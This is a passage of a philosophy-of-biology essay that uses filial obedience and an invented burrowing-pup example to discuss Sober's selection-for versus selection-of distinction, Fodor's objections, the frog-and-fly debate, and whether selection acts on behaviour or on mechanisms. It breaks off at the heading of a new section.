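# Selecting for an outcome or for the mechanism behind it: the case of filial obedience

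## The question and the terms it needs

Filial obedience is the tendency of young creatures to do what their parents tell them. Biologists usually explain widespread, inherited tendencies of this kind by natural selection, in which variants that help their bearers leave offspring become more common over generations. Dawkins (2005) gave a well-known version of this explanation for humans in *The Science of Religion*. He argued that humans rely on the accumulated experience of earlier generations more than any other species does. A child could in principle learn by experience not to swim among crocodiles, but a child whose brain came with the rule of thumb "obey your parents" would be more likely to survive to adulthood.

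Suppose that in some species obedient young survive more often than disobedient ones, and obedience has become common as a result. One biologist says that selection favoured obeying one's parents. Another says that selection favoured a set of neural parts, perhaps one that responds to the mother's voice and one that links this response to stopping or approaching, and that these parts happen to produce obedience when a mother is around. The two can agree about every birth and death in the history of the species and still expect different things of the animal. The first may expect an animal built around one simple principle, while the second may expect an intricate one that obeys only in conditions like those in which its ancestors lived.

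### The terms, with obedience as the example

A *selector* is any process that keeps some variants and discards others. Examples include natural selection, a dog breeder's practice of mating only the puppies that come when called, and a training procedure that keeps whichever settings of a program score best at following instructions. The *end-outcome* is what happens, whatever produces it. In this case, the end-outcome is that the child does what the parent says. The *mechanism* is the inherited, learned or written machinery that produces the outcome, usually called "circuitry" when it is neural.

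A *specification* is a statement of the test an outcome must pass. The breeder could write one down, such as "comes within ten seconds, nine times out of ten". Nobody writes one for natural selection, so "the child does what the parent says" is then a biologist's later summary of which young tended to live. A *realisation* is a mechanism whose outcome passes the test, and one specification usually has many. A young animal might do as its mother says because it dreads punishment, because it approaches any familiar voice, or because it understands the order and wants to please her.

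*Fitness* is expected reproductive success, and natural selection favours variants that have more of it. It is "expected" because chance also affects who survives. Lightning can kill the most obedient child even if obedience improves children's prospects on average. It is reproductive because survival matters to selection only when it leads to reproduction. Konner (2021), in *Nine Levels of Explanation*, illustrates this with an experiment on gulls. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues laid out gulls' eggs and found that crows and herring gulls discovered them more readily when an empty shell lay four inches away. Parent gulls remove such shells from the nest, and Konner points out that this habit raises a parent's reproductive success without helping the parent itself survive. Obedience does help the child itself survive, but it too spreads only if the children it saves go on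 to breed.

Selection also needs *heritable variation*, differences between individuals that their offspring tend to share. In an invented example, half the young of one generation are obedient, 60 per cent of the obedient and 50 per cent of the disobedient live to breed, and all survivors breed equally and have offspring exactly like themselves. If the obedient share is *p*, the share in the next generation is 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)). It rises from 50 per cent to about 54.5 per cent in one generation and to about 86 per cent in ten. If the obedient young instead obeyed only because their mothers happened to have loud voices that year, the same number would die, but the next generation would start again from half. The formula has no term for *how* the obedient young come to obey, so any heritable mechanism that gave them the same survival would spread at the same rate.

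Obedience is a relation between two animals, one giving orders and one carrying them out, and a relation is hard to treat as something inherited. Dawkins makes this point about the pecking order in hens. Hens in a settled hierarchy fight little and lay more eggs, but he rejects the question of what survival value the hierarchy has, because groups do not have genes. The proper question is about an individual hen's readiness to defer to a stronger one, which either varies genetically or easily might. By the same reasoning, the trait to look for in filial obedience is the child's tendency to comply, rather than the family's habit of command and compliance. A heritable tendency does not need to depend on a single gene. Konner notes that biologists have modelled altruism as if one gene controlled it, and that such models require only one gene, among many, that promotes it.

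### How a behaviour works and why it spread

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1961 that a question like "why does the child obey?" has two kinds of answer. *Proximate* causes are those at work in the animal and its surroundings at the time. *Ultimate* causes are evolutionary, and Mayr described them as causes "that have a history" (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*). His example, which Konner retells, was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were that the days had become short enough to trigger migration in its body and that northerly winds had brought cold air that day. The ultimate causes were that warblers that stay the winter starve and that this one carried evolved genes that made it migrate in response to such stimuli.

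Tinbergen divided the field more finely in 1963, into four questions, which CARTA, a centre for research on human origins, sorts into two proximate and two ultimate ones. All four apply to an obedient child:

- How does obedience develop in the individual? (proximate: perhaps through early attachment and repeated correction)
- How does it work? (proximate: which sights and sounds set it off, and through which circuits)
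- What is its evolutionary history? (ultimate: whether ancestral species had it, and in what form)
- Why did it do better than the alternatives that could have evolved? (ultimate: disobedient young met more crocodiles)

An explanation of what immediately causes a behavior does not compete with an explanation of why it evolved. Mayr, in *Changing ideologies*, a 1997 interview, held that a full explanation of any biological phenomenon requires both. Confusion arises when someone offers one as a refutation of the other. Konner describes a critic of evolutionary explanations who asked her students whether they were trying to produce a baby when they slept with someone at three in the morning, and who thought the obvious answer settled the matter. But the students' conscious motives don't show why the desire evolved. Similarly, crocodiles can be the reason that children who obey out of dread of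 a scolding are common, even if those children never think about crocodiles.

Biologists have argued over how sharp the line is between proximate and ultimate causes. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, asked whether the dichotomy is still useful. According to Konner, they object that characteristics an animal acquires in its lifetime can be sources of selection, so development is not purely proximate. For example, parents who reward obedience change what their children learn, and thereby change which inherited tendencies selection favours. Konner answers that Mayr knew about such feedback and never denied it. *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) finds errors in Mayr's essay but keeps a version of the distinction, between dynamical and statistical explanations. Even Niche Construction's *The evolutionary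 significance of proximate causes*, which objects to Mayr's strict separation, accepts that the two sorts of cause answer different questions and are not alternatives, which is all the filial case requires.

The distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations does not resolve the opening disagreement, because both biologists were offering ultimate explanations. One named obedience and the other circuitry as the feature that made the difference to the survival of the young, and a neural part can make that difference just as a behaviour can. Mayr counted the warbler's genes, which build its machinery, among the ultimate causes.

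The usual test of an ultimate explanation does not separate the two answers either. Dawkins proposes an experiment on why flies groom themselves. The experimenter watches a pair and scares both into flight whenever fly A begins to groom. After two hours A has not groomed, while B has been scared just as often but has had plenty of time to groom. If A now flies worse than B, tastes sugar less keenly or is more easily caught by a chameleon, grooming is useful. A similar experiment on obedience could prevent some of the young from carrying out orders and count the survivors. But that would remove the behaviour and leave its mechanism in place, and the count alone could not show which mechanism produced the behaviour.

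### Three readings of "obedience"

Part of the difficulty is that "the young are obedient" can mean three things. It can describe a *pattern of behaviour*, in which their actions match what their parents say. It can attribute a *goal* to them, meaning that they aim to do what their parents say and choose their actions accordingly. Or it can loosely describe a *rule of thumb*, such as "when you hear this call, go to it", which usually has the same effect as obedience.

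Dawkins's example of a rule of thumb is the moth. Insects steer in a straight line by keeping the light of the moon at a fixed angle to the eye, say 30 degrees. This works because the moon is so far away that its rays arrive parallel. A candle's rays spread out like spokes, so a moth that holds the same angle to them spirals into the flame. An observer who had seen moths only on moonlit nights might well conclude that they had the goal of flying straight. Attributing a goal to an animal is a stronger claim than attributing a rule of thumb. *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* illustrates the difference by comparing an urge to mate with anything that has a red dot on it, which an animal can execute as a simple program, with an urge to maximise one's own genetic fitness, combined with a brain big enough to work out what that takes. The goal of obeying one's parents also differs from the goal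 of fitness. The agents imagined in *Thou Art Godshatter*, who care only about fitness, would obey their parents only when doing so increased their fitness.

The three readings are hard to tell apart in ordinary family life, but a case with an impostor distinguishes them. Suppose the young of some burrowing animal know their mother by her call. A mother orders her pup to stay inside, and the pup watches her walk off to the east. A minute later, a rival female to the west closely imitates the mother's call and summons the pup out.

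If obedience is a pattern of behaviour, the pup's response can be classified but not predicted. The only order from a parent was to stay, so a pup that stays has obeyed and one that comes out has disobeyed, whatever went on in its head. The goal reading predicts that a pup will stay if it aims to do as its mother says and can combine what it saw with what it hears, because it then has reason to doubt the caller. A pup with the rule of thumb will come out. It is working normally, since the call met the rule's condition, but it disobeys its mother by following the same rule that makes it obedient on other days.

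The contrast between goal and rule is one of degree. A pup with the goal still has to recognise its mother by some cue, so a good enough impostor will fool it. A pup with a rule can have a better one that requires the right call, the right smell and a caller in the right direction. With enough conditions, the rule will produce the same behaviour as the goal in any test that an experimenter is likely to stage. The two pups will still differ in how they handle evidence that the rule doesn't cover.

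If no impostor ever calls, the two pups behave the same way and survive equally often, apart from any effect of the resources needed to grow and run the extra machinery. If impostors are common, the credulous pup survives less often. OnlySky's *Is religion rooted in childhood gullibility* argues against Dawkins that a learner who believes whatever its elders say is open to exploitation, so more vigilant rivals should outcompete it. Researchers on cultural evolution call this the "evil teacher problem". The article also cites evidence from developmental psychology that children weigh a speaker's past accuracy and apparent confidence, and that they turn to other children rather than adults for news about toys. This is a good reason to doubt that human children follow the rule unconditionally. It bears less directly on obedience, because most of the evidence concerns what children believe, and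 a child can believe the warning about crocodiles and swim anyway. Dawkins offered the rule only as an example and said he was more attached to the general method of asking what an odd behaviour is a by-product of. A child who checks its sources may also be following a rule of thumb with more conditions.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

One question is what selection can be said to favour: the behaviour, the goal, the rule or the circuits. This is a question about which property of the successful young explains their success, which the philosopher Elliott Sober calls "selection for". The other question is how complex we should expect the resulting agent to be. One measure of complexity is description length, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing in a fixed language. This second question is about the creature itself, and answering the first does not settle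 it.

Suppose that selection favoured obedience itself. "Do what your parents say" is a short specification, but its length doesn't show how complex a creature must be to satisfy it. In one species, parents give only one order, an alarm call, and the young obey by freezing. In another, a parent says "don't touch those berries unless your sister has eaten some", and obeying takes language, memory and some grasp of who one's sister is. It is also not obvious that a genome could hold anything corresponding to the phrase. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes cannot directly specify circuitry that detects when a person is thinking about a learned concept such as death. If that is right, and if "parent" is a learned concept too, then inherited machinery has to start from something cruder, such as a voice or a smell, and produce obedience from there.

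Suppose instead that selection favoured the circuitry behind obedience. It would not follow that the animal is complex, because the circuitry could be small. The obedient young may have differed from their rivals by one connection, between an ear that could already pick out the mother's call and a habit of freezing that had evolved as a defence against hawks. Selection would then have favoured a small piece of mechanism in an animal that was already intricate for other reasons. A biologist who knew everything about the fate of that connection would still have to examine the rest of the animal to find out how complex it is.

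## What it means to select for a property

Elliott Sober illustrated the difference between selection *for* a property and selection *of* it with a child's toy in 1984, and defended the example in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy contains a stack of disks with gaps between them. Each disk has holes in it, and the holes get smaller from top to bottom. The toy also contains balls. The large ones are all red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green, so you can tell a ball's size from its colour.

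A child turns the toy upside down and shakes it until all the balls collect at one end, then sets it upright and shakes it again. The red balls are too big for the holes in the top disk and stay where they are. The yellow balls drop through and stop in the middle. The green balls fit through every hole and end up at the bottom.

The balls at the bottom are all small and all green, so there has been selection of small balls and of green ones. But there has been selection only for smallness, because a ball's size determined how far it fell and its colour made no difference. The toy never held a small red ball or a large green one, but the small red ball would have fallen to the bottom and the large green one would have stayed at the top.

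Sober's general definition is that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms there to reproduce more successfully. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says selection of a trait means only that individuals with the trait have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, for whatever reason. Hearts, for example, pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If some animals in a population have hearts and others don't, the animals with hearts will leave more offspring, so there is selection of thumping, but selection for pumping only.

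Traits can occur together for several reasons. One gene may have two effects, which biologists call pleiotropy, or two genes may sit so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. If a gene that made young animals obey their mothers also gave them white paws, white paws would spread along with obedience, and could do so even if they were slightly harmful.

Luque (2016) points out in *From Toys to Games* that the toy works as a filter, whereas natural selection can occur even when every individual survives and breeds. He imagines ten healthy birds that arrive on an island with plenty of food. Two metabolise food twice as fast as the others and so have more time to breed. All ten leave descendants, but the genes of the fast pair spread faster. Luque replaces the toy with a computer game in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball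 adds one. The game starts with one ball of each colour. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, so blue has gone from half of the population to 88 per cent without the loss of any balls. Sober's definition covers this case, because it requires only that the trait cause more reproduction. Obedience could likewise spread in a species whose disobedient young all survive, if they later have fewer young than the obedient ones do.

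### Parent, feeder or call

Suppose parents in the burrowing species imagined earlier have always fed their pups and summoned them with a particular call. A pup that heeds its parents therefore also heeds whichever adults feed it, and heeds that call. Pups that do this survive more often than pups that ignore everyone. There has been selection of all three properties, but we can't tell from the survival figures alone which of them there was selection for.

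Fostering can separate them. An experimenter moves newborn pups to another burrow, where an unrelated female feeds them and uses the same call. In other arrangements, a pup's own mother calls it while another female feeds it, or a stranger calls it. In each arrangement, the experimenter lets some pups go to the caller, holds others back, and later compares how many in each group live to breed. The difference is the benefit of heeding that adult. The table shows which arrangements should produce a benefit, depending on what makes heeding an adult worthwhile.

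| Who gives the call | If parentage matters | If feeding matters | If only the call matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pup's mother, who also feeds it | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| A foster mother who feeds it | No benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| The pup's mother, while another female feeds it | Benefit | No benefit | Benefit |
| A stranger who does not feed it | No benefit | No benefit | Benefit |

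Each pattern has a possible explanation. Parentage might matter if only genetic parents take risks to protect a pup that comes to them. Feeding might matter if the adult that feeds a pup knows the ground around its burrow. The call alone might matter if every adult gives it only when a hawk is overhead, because a pup would then benefit from heeding it from anyone.

Suppose the experimenter finds the second pattern, in which pups benefit from going to whichever female feeds them. Then there is selection for heeding the feeder, and heeding one's parents has spread only because parents do the feeding. Parentage, like the colour of the balls, only accompanies the property being selected for. The call is a harder case, because answering it may be the only way a pup can find its feeder. If so, answering does contribute to the pup's survival.

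The experimenter has to count survivors as well as watch which adults the pups approach. If pups run to a foster mother as readily as to their own, their tendency doesn't depend on parentage, as with young birds that imprint on a moving object soon after hatching. But this describes only the mechanism that pups have today. They might run to any adult that gives the call but benefit only when the caller feeds them.

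Sober recommends the same kind of manipulation for hearts. A biologist could stop hearts from pumping while letting them thump, then muffle the thumping while letting them pump, and see how the animals fare each time. Similarly, when two genes always occur together in the wild, geneticists can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the organisms reproduce.

Even if no pup in the history of the species ever grew up with foster parents, there can still be a fact about whether ancestral pups survived because they heeded their parents or because they heeded whoever fed them, just as there was a fact about where a small red ball would have gone. But biologists would have no natural cases in which the parents and the feeders were different animals. They would have to create foster families now and assume that the causes of survival have stayed much the same. If hawks had since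 disappeared from the area, the experiment might find no benefit in heeding the call even though there was once strong selection for it.

### Fodor's argument

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. Suppose that all the small dark things that fly past a frog are flies, and all the flies are small and dark. A process that picks out frogs that catch flies then also picks out frogs that catch small dark things. Yet selection *for* catching flies need not be selection *for* catching small dark things. Philosophers call a context like "selection for" *intensional* because replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true sentence into a false one. Beliefs are the usual example, since a person can believe that Venus is the morning star without believing that it is the evening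 star.

A breeder's intentions could determine which property she selects for. Fodor imagines a granny who breeds zinnias to sell on market day, and whose best-selling zinnias happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for market value rather than roots because she has market value in mind. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor doubts that anything else could determine which property it selects for.

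Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs it roughly as follows, for two traits that always occur together in a population:

1. If there is selection for one trait and not for its companion, certain statements about what would have happened must be true. For example, if the traits had come apart, the favoured trait would have spread and its companion would not.
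2. These statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.
5. So it is false that there is selection for one trait and not for its companion.

Fodor denies that such laws exist because the value of a trait depends so heavily on circumstances. In a passage Sober quotes, Fodor says the generalisation that small creatures are fitter than big ones is no better than the reverse, since the world contains vast numbers of both. He compares fitness with wealth. People get rich by inheritance, shrewdness, luck or highway robbery, and no general theory is likely to cover all of these.

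Sober agrees that natural selection has no mind, and that claims about selection for a trait imply something about what would have happened in other circumstances. His main reply is that "selection for" names a causal relation. Selection for pumping blood means that pumping blood caused animals to reproduce more, which can be true without anyone having pumping in mind. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that a person who gets tipsy on Scotch with ice can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying Scotch alone and then ice water alone. Sober argues that they can't accept this method for drinks and reject it for hearts. The experimenter has a mind, but discovers a causal fact about a mindless process. A colleague of Fodor's had made a similar point in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007) about traits that occur together.

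Sober also thinks there are laws of the kind Fodor denies. The gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else with mass, but this shows only that a law of gravity must include a variable for each of them. A law about selection must similarly include variables for the environment. His example is a model of sex ratios that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If each offspring has one mother and one father, mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, and males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

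Suppose that 60 males and 40 females have 120 young between them. The average male has two young and the average female has three, so a parent who produces daughters can expect more grandchildren than one who produces the same number of sons. The model applies to any population that meets its conditions, including populations that have never existed, so it can support statements about what would have happened. Sober regards such models as mathematical truths when biologists state them carefully. If only empirical generalisations count as laws, as a critic might say, then facts about selection need not rest on laws. As for wealth, Sober replies that a theory can describe many different conditions that produce selection for a trait without identifying anything they all share.

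Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had two objections to the toy itself. The first was that we know it sorts by size only because we know how it works inside. Sober answers that the result depends on how the balls' sizes compare with the holes', which is a relation between a thing and its surroundings, as fitness is. The second objection was that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest pieces and someone panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that we stipulate whether falling to the bottom or staying at the top counts as success. Either way, size makes the difference and colour does not. In natural selection, success is surviving and reproducing, so nobody needs to stipulate it.

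In a reply to critics written for the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that when two traits always occur together, there is a fact about which one causes fitness, and that scientists can in principle discover it. Their remaining disagreement with Sober is over whether the theory of natural selection can explain the difference between the trait that causes fitness and the one that accompanies it. They deny that it can. Sober thinks there is nothing further to explain. In his view, selection for a trait is the same fact as the trait's causing greater reproductive success, so no additional mechanism could connect them.

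The case of the pups doesn't depend on whether biology has a general theory of adaptation. If heeding the feeder can cause survival while heeding parents merely accompanies it, as both sides could accept, then a well-designed fostering experiment is the right way to find out which of the two causes survival.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that breeding is a straightforward case, because we can ask breeders which traits they wanted and which, such as floppy ears, came along by accident. But their answers would reveal their aims, and Sober's definition concerns causes. A breeder who wants loyal dogs might keep the puppies that come when called. A puppy that comes because it hopes for food passes this test as easily as a loyal one, so there is selection for coming when called, whatever the breeder wants. Her intentions matter only through their effect on which puppies she keeps. If she fed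 all the puppies before calling them, those that come only when hungry would fail, and the causes of success would change.

### The frog and the fly

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, reviews a debate about what the inner states of animals represent. Fodor's frog is an example from that debate. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing moves past at a certain distance and speed. Its eyes can't distinguish a fly from a bee or a pellet. For simplicity, philosophers usually pretend that frogs eat only flies. Where frogs evolved, enough of the small dark moving things were flies for this behaviour to benefit the frogs. The question is whether the mechanism's function is to catch food or to detect small dark moving things.

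The answer matters to *teleological* theories of representation, which hold that a mechanism's function is the effect that explains why there was selection for it, and that this function determines what the mechanism's states represent. If the function of the frog's mechanism is to detect food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misperceived it, but if the function is to detect small dark moving things, the frog has perceived the pellet correctly and is unlucky that it isn't food.

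Many defenders of teleological theories say that the frog detects flies or food. They argue that frogs would never have evolved to snap at the dark things if those had been pellets, and that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at those. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro add that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was, and they conclude that the frog represents food.

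The philosopher Karen Neander gives a lower-level answer, that the frog represents something small, dark and moving. This description suits neuroscientists who want to know how the frog's visual system works, because the system responds to these features. It also fits the fact that a frog may snap at a pellet even when its eyes and brain are working normally. But it doesn't explain why snapping at such things was useful, and defenders of the higher-level answers want the function to include that.

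In a 1995 paper that Artiga discusses, the philosophers Goode and Griffiths reject the choice. They point out that the reasoning that leads from dark things to flies, and from flies to food, also leads beyond food. If food had not increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By this reasoning, the frog would represent only "a fitness-enhancing thing", and, as Artiga adds, so would every other animal with evolved representations.

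Goode and Griffiths illustrate the problem with the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Sober's test easily establishes that there was selection for warmth and not for weight, since a warm, light coat would have spread and a cold, heavy one would not. But the same test appears to show selection for being fitness-enhancing and not for being warm, which is absurd. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the test works only for properties at the same level of explanation. They allow that population geneticists may describe the frog as detecting fitness-enhancing things, ecologists as detecting flies, and neuroanatomists as detecting moving dark spots. These descriptions complement each other, so the indeterminacy is real but harmless.

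Artiga argues that both sides misuse Sober's distinction. He interprets Goode and Griffiths's "levels" as the relation between red and coloured, or between a function and whatever carries it out. A ball can't be red without being coloured, so we can't ask what would have happened to a red ball with no colour, and Sober's test can't be applied. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, perhaps in the tropics, a fly might not be food, and a small dark moving thing might not be a fly. Since each of these properties can occur without the other, a difference of level can't be what prevents the test from working.

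He objects that the argument for flies changes too much at once. In Sober's test, we alter one possible cause, hold everything else fixed and consider whether the same result would follow. If we repainted the balls in the toy, the same balls would still fall. But if we turned flies into red triangles and changed nothing else, frogs would starve rather than acquire a mechanism for detecting red triangles. They would also starve if the small dark things turned out to be pellets. Each property on the list contributed to the frogs' success, and Sober's test was meant to separate causes from properties that are not causes.

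The argument that the frog represents flies requires imagining frogs with a different visual system. The prey those frogs would have evolved to catch depends on whether other nutritious animals were too fast, too big or poisonous. Artiga finds it implausible that such facts determine what actual frogs represent.

Artiga is right that these properties don't always occur together and that Sober's test doesn't choose among them. But much of Goode and Griffiths's position still holds, because properties that can occur separately can still be part of the same explanation. The frog snapped at an object because it was small, dark and moving, and snapping was worthwhile because the object was food. Sober's definition of an adaptation covers both facts. A trait is an adaptation for some effect if it evolved because there was selection for it, and if there was selection for it because it had that effect.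 So the trait can be snapping at small dark moving things, and it can be an adaptation for getting food. This describes what there was selection for and why, but it doesn't settle what the frog represents.

The pup's response to the call fits the same pattern. If going to the call brought pups to the adult that fed them, and being near that adult kept them alive, then there was selection for going to the call because it had those effects. Heeding the call and heeding the feeder are successive steps in one explanation. Heeding one's parents *as parents* is not part of that explanation if the fostering experiment shows that parentage makes no difference.

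### Which alternatives existed

In *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007), the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters distinguishes causes that could make a difference from those that actually make one in a particular population. An actual difference maker has to vary among the population's members, and its variation has to account for the variation in the effect. Waters starts from an account on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would, under suitable conditions, change the second. On this account, a pup's survival has an enormous number of causes. Having ears is one, because deaf pups would miss the call. But if every pup in a population can hear, hearing doesn't explain why some outlived others.

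Sober builds a similar restriction into his 2008 definition, which compares a trait only with the alternatives present in the population. Suppose some ancestral pups went to the call, the rest ignored all adults, and none ever followed its feeder by smell. Then there was selection for answering the call over ignoring it, but not over following the smell, because there were no smell-followers to do worse. If an experimenter bred some today, they might survive more often than the others, particularly where impostors are common. That would show that smell is the better guide, but it would not change the fact that the ancestral pups spread by answering the call.

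This makes claims about selection for obedience more modest than they sound. If the only alternative was to ignore adults altogether, almost any tendency to respond to them might have spread. The spread of one such tendency is weak evidence that it was the best way of being obedient, or that it resembles what a parent would mean by "obedience".

### Descriptions that remain open

Experimenters can use interventions to test whether selection was for heeding parents or heeding feeders, or for obedience or white paws, because they can in principle change one without the other. Interventions are less useful when one description is a special case of another, as "the pup comes in when its mother orders it in" is of "the pup does what its mother orders". A pup that comes in when ordered is also obeying an order, so no experiment can produce the first behaviour without the second. If ancestral mothers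 never gave any other order, both descriptions fit everything that affected the pups' survival.

The two descriptions do differ about a new order, such as an order to leave the burrow by a different exit. One pup might be able to follow it, while another might only know how to come in. If no ancestor ever received such an order, the ability to follow it never affected survival. The broader ability might still exist because it came with the machinery that made pups come in. To find out, a biologist has to give the new order and watch what the pup does, or examine how the pup works.

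Obedience and the circuitry that produces it are related in yet another way. The same circuitry could fail to produce obedience in a pup whose mother had lost her voice, and different circuitry could produce equally obedient pups. An experimenter could therefore separate the two, but ordinarily the circuitry helps the pup largely by making it obey, so they are not independent in the way size and colour are. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby disagreed with the biologist Richard Alexander about whether selection in such cases acts on the behaviour or on the mechanism that produces it.

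## Whether selection acts on behaviour or on its machinery

Cosmides and Tooby wrote in *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987) that natural selection "can only select for mechanisms that produce behavior". Alexander wrote in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990) that "selection acts most directly on behavior" and affects mechanisms only through their influence on behaviour. Cosmides and Tooby would therefore agree with the biologist at the outset who said selection favoured the circuitry behind obedience, and Alexander with the one who said it favoured obeying.

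### Digestion, reflexes and what an animal can inherit

Cosmides and Tooby compare behaviour with digestion. Natural selection can only rearrange tissues and molecules, and in humans the results include teeth, an enzyme in saliva, an acid-filled stomach and a colon that absorbs. When these organs work, molecules from plants and animals end up in our own tissues. We call that effect digestion, and nobody inherits it separately from the organs. Similarly, people inherit a reflex arc, which makes their legs swing when a doctor taps their knees. Behaviour in general is what a mechanism does when information reaches it.

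They accept that "selecting for behaviours" is a convenient shorthand, but they think it delayed the study of human behaviour by years, because it encouraged researchers to go straight from evolutionary theory to what people do and skip the psychology in between. One mechanism can produce different behaviour in different animals. An individual's best course may depend on its size, health, how many siblings it can rely on and what the rest of the population is doing. A pup might obey its mother while it is small and ignore her once it can forage, with no change in its machinery. A researcher who averaged over such pups and reported that the species is 70 per cent obedient would have missed this pattern. Mechanisms also produce bad results in conditions that ancestors rarely met. They give the example of our ability to walk, which doesn't help us when someone chases us off a cliff.

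In this debate, "mechanism" usually means a program for processing information, rather than particular nerve cells. A newborn herring gull pecks at the red dot on its parent's beak, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Each bird follows a simple rule that links what it perceives to what it does. A robot could follow the same rule with silicon circuits, so very different hardware might run the same program. Different programs might also produce the same behaviour. For example, one species may recognise its kin by imprinting on them early in life, and another by comparing their features.

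Alexander starts from the other end of the causal chain, with behaviour. A pup's circuits affect its reproduction through what they make it do. If a mutation altered how the pup recognised its mother without changing its behaviour or using extra food, it would not affect how many young the pup later had. He applies the same reasoning to other outward features of an organism, which biologists call its *phenotype*.

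Cosmides and Tooby don't dispute this. In their passage on digestion, they write that a rearrangement of tissue succeeds or fails under selection because of its effects. Both sides can therefore agree that a pup inherits machinery, and that this machinery spread because it made pups obey. People who say that selection acts on mechanisms are describing what an animal can pass on, while people who say that it acts on behaviour are describing which effect caused the machinery to spread. The two sides disagreed more substantially about how to do research.

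### What to study first

Alexander thinks researchers have to study behaviour first, because they can't confidently identify a mechanism until they have a reasonable idea of what it is for. About half a century before he wrote, a prominent entomologist scoffed at the idea that the sound-making devices on crickets' wings had anything to do with communication, and compared their noise to the creaking of a knight's armour. Biologists paid little attention, because such elaborate devices were very unlikely to be accidents. But an effect can be useful without being a function. In an example Alexander borrows from the biologist George Williams, a fox raids a chicken house and walks home through deep snow in its own tracks. The tracks make the walk easier, but nobody infers that fox feet evolved to make paths.

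Alexander's best historical case is Darwin's treatment of sterile insects. Darwin noticed that some social insects spend their lives helping relatives and have no young, and saw that this behaviour threatened his whole theory. He gave a plausible account of how selection could have produced it, though he knew nothing about genes. William Hamilton developed the argument more than a century later. Alexander thinks that critics who demand the underlying psychology at the outset would have had to reject Darwin's explanation too.

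Cosmides and Tooby recommend starting with the problem that the animal's ancestors had to solve. Their example is help between relatives. According to the theory of kin selection, a tendency to help a relative can spread only if the helper's loss is less than the relative's gain multiplied by how closely the two are related. An animal that follows this rule must be able to tell who its relatives are, how closely related they are and how much it would lose by helping. Researchers can look for cues that would supply this information and reject any proposed program that couldn't solve the problem. For obedience, they would ask what a pup needs to know to obey its mother, and then which sounds and smells in the burrow could provide that information.

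The two programmes are closer than they appear from the quotations. Cosmides and Tooby write that it is nearly impossible to find out how a psychological mechanism works without knowing its function, and Alexander quotes this sentence in support of his own view. He disagrees with them, and more sharply with the anthropologist Donald Symons, about where to find evidence of function. Symons had written that design usually shows up in an animal's psychology rather than its behaviour, a claim Alexander calls "precisely backward".

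Symons and Alexander's dispute over polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, shows how hard it is to separate behaviour from mechanism. Two researchers had described Tibetan polyandry as an adaptation to unusual local conditions. Symons objected that an adaptation for polyandry would require that people who married this way in such conditions had left more descendants, and that their success had shaped the mechanism behind the behaviour. Alexander answered that people inherit abilities to weigh benefits against drawbacks and to imitate success, and that these lead to polyandry where it is advantageous. His father, a farmer, planted along the contours of his hills and made grass waterways before any of his neighbours, after reading about these methods in magazines and circulars. The ability to pick out a promising innovation may well have an evolutionary history, even though there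 are no genes for grass waterways.

This is a good answer to Symons, but it locates the adaptation in a decision-making ability, which Cosmides and Tooby would call a mechanism. As with the surviving pups, counting the children of polyandrous Tibetans could not show whether people have special machinery for polyandry or a general ability to copy what works. But a researcher who had never watched pups would not know there was any obedience to explain. Alexander advises researchers to keep checking findings about behaviour and mechanisms against each other, which seems better than a general rule about which should come first.

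A list of the problems that ancestors solved doesn't reveal how many mechanisms they had. Cosmides and Tooby argued that a woman who used her taste in food to choose a mate would choose a very strange one, and concluded that different problems need different mechanisms. Buller objects in *Evolutionary Psychology* that this confuses the solution to a problem with the mechanism that produces it. A girl who learns by imitation might choose plump, juicy peaches because her parents do. If she learned about mates the same way, she would copy how other women choose men, rather than apply her criteria for peaches. Likewise, a pup that comes when its mother calls and avoids the berries she avoids might do both through one habit of attending to her.

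Buller also doubts that selection shaped the specialised circuits found in adult brains. Genes direct the growth of surplus cells and connections, and competition among the cells, driven largely by sensory input, then eliminates many of them. He concludes that this flexible process is the adaptation and the adult circuits are its products. Similarly, the immune system's way of making antibodies is an adaptation, but the particular antibodies in someone's blood are not. This is a good reason not to assume that a pup inherits a finished obedience circuit. But if some genes bias development towards a circuit that recognises the mother's call, and these genes spread because pups with the circuit survived, then the circuit helps explain why they spread, even though no gene specifies its connections one by one.

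### Two circuits that obey equally often

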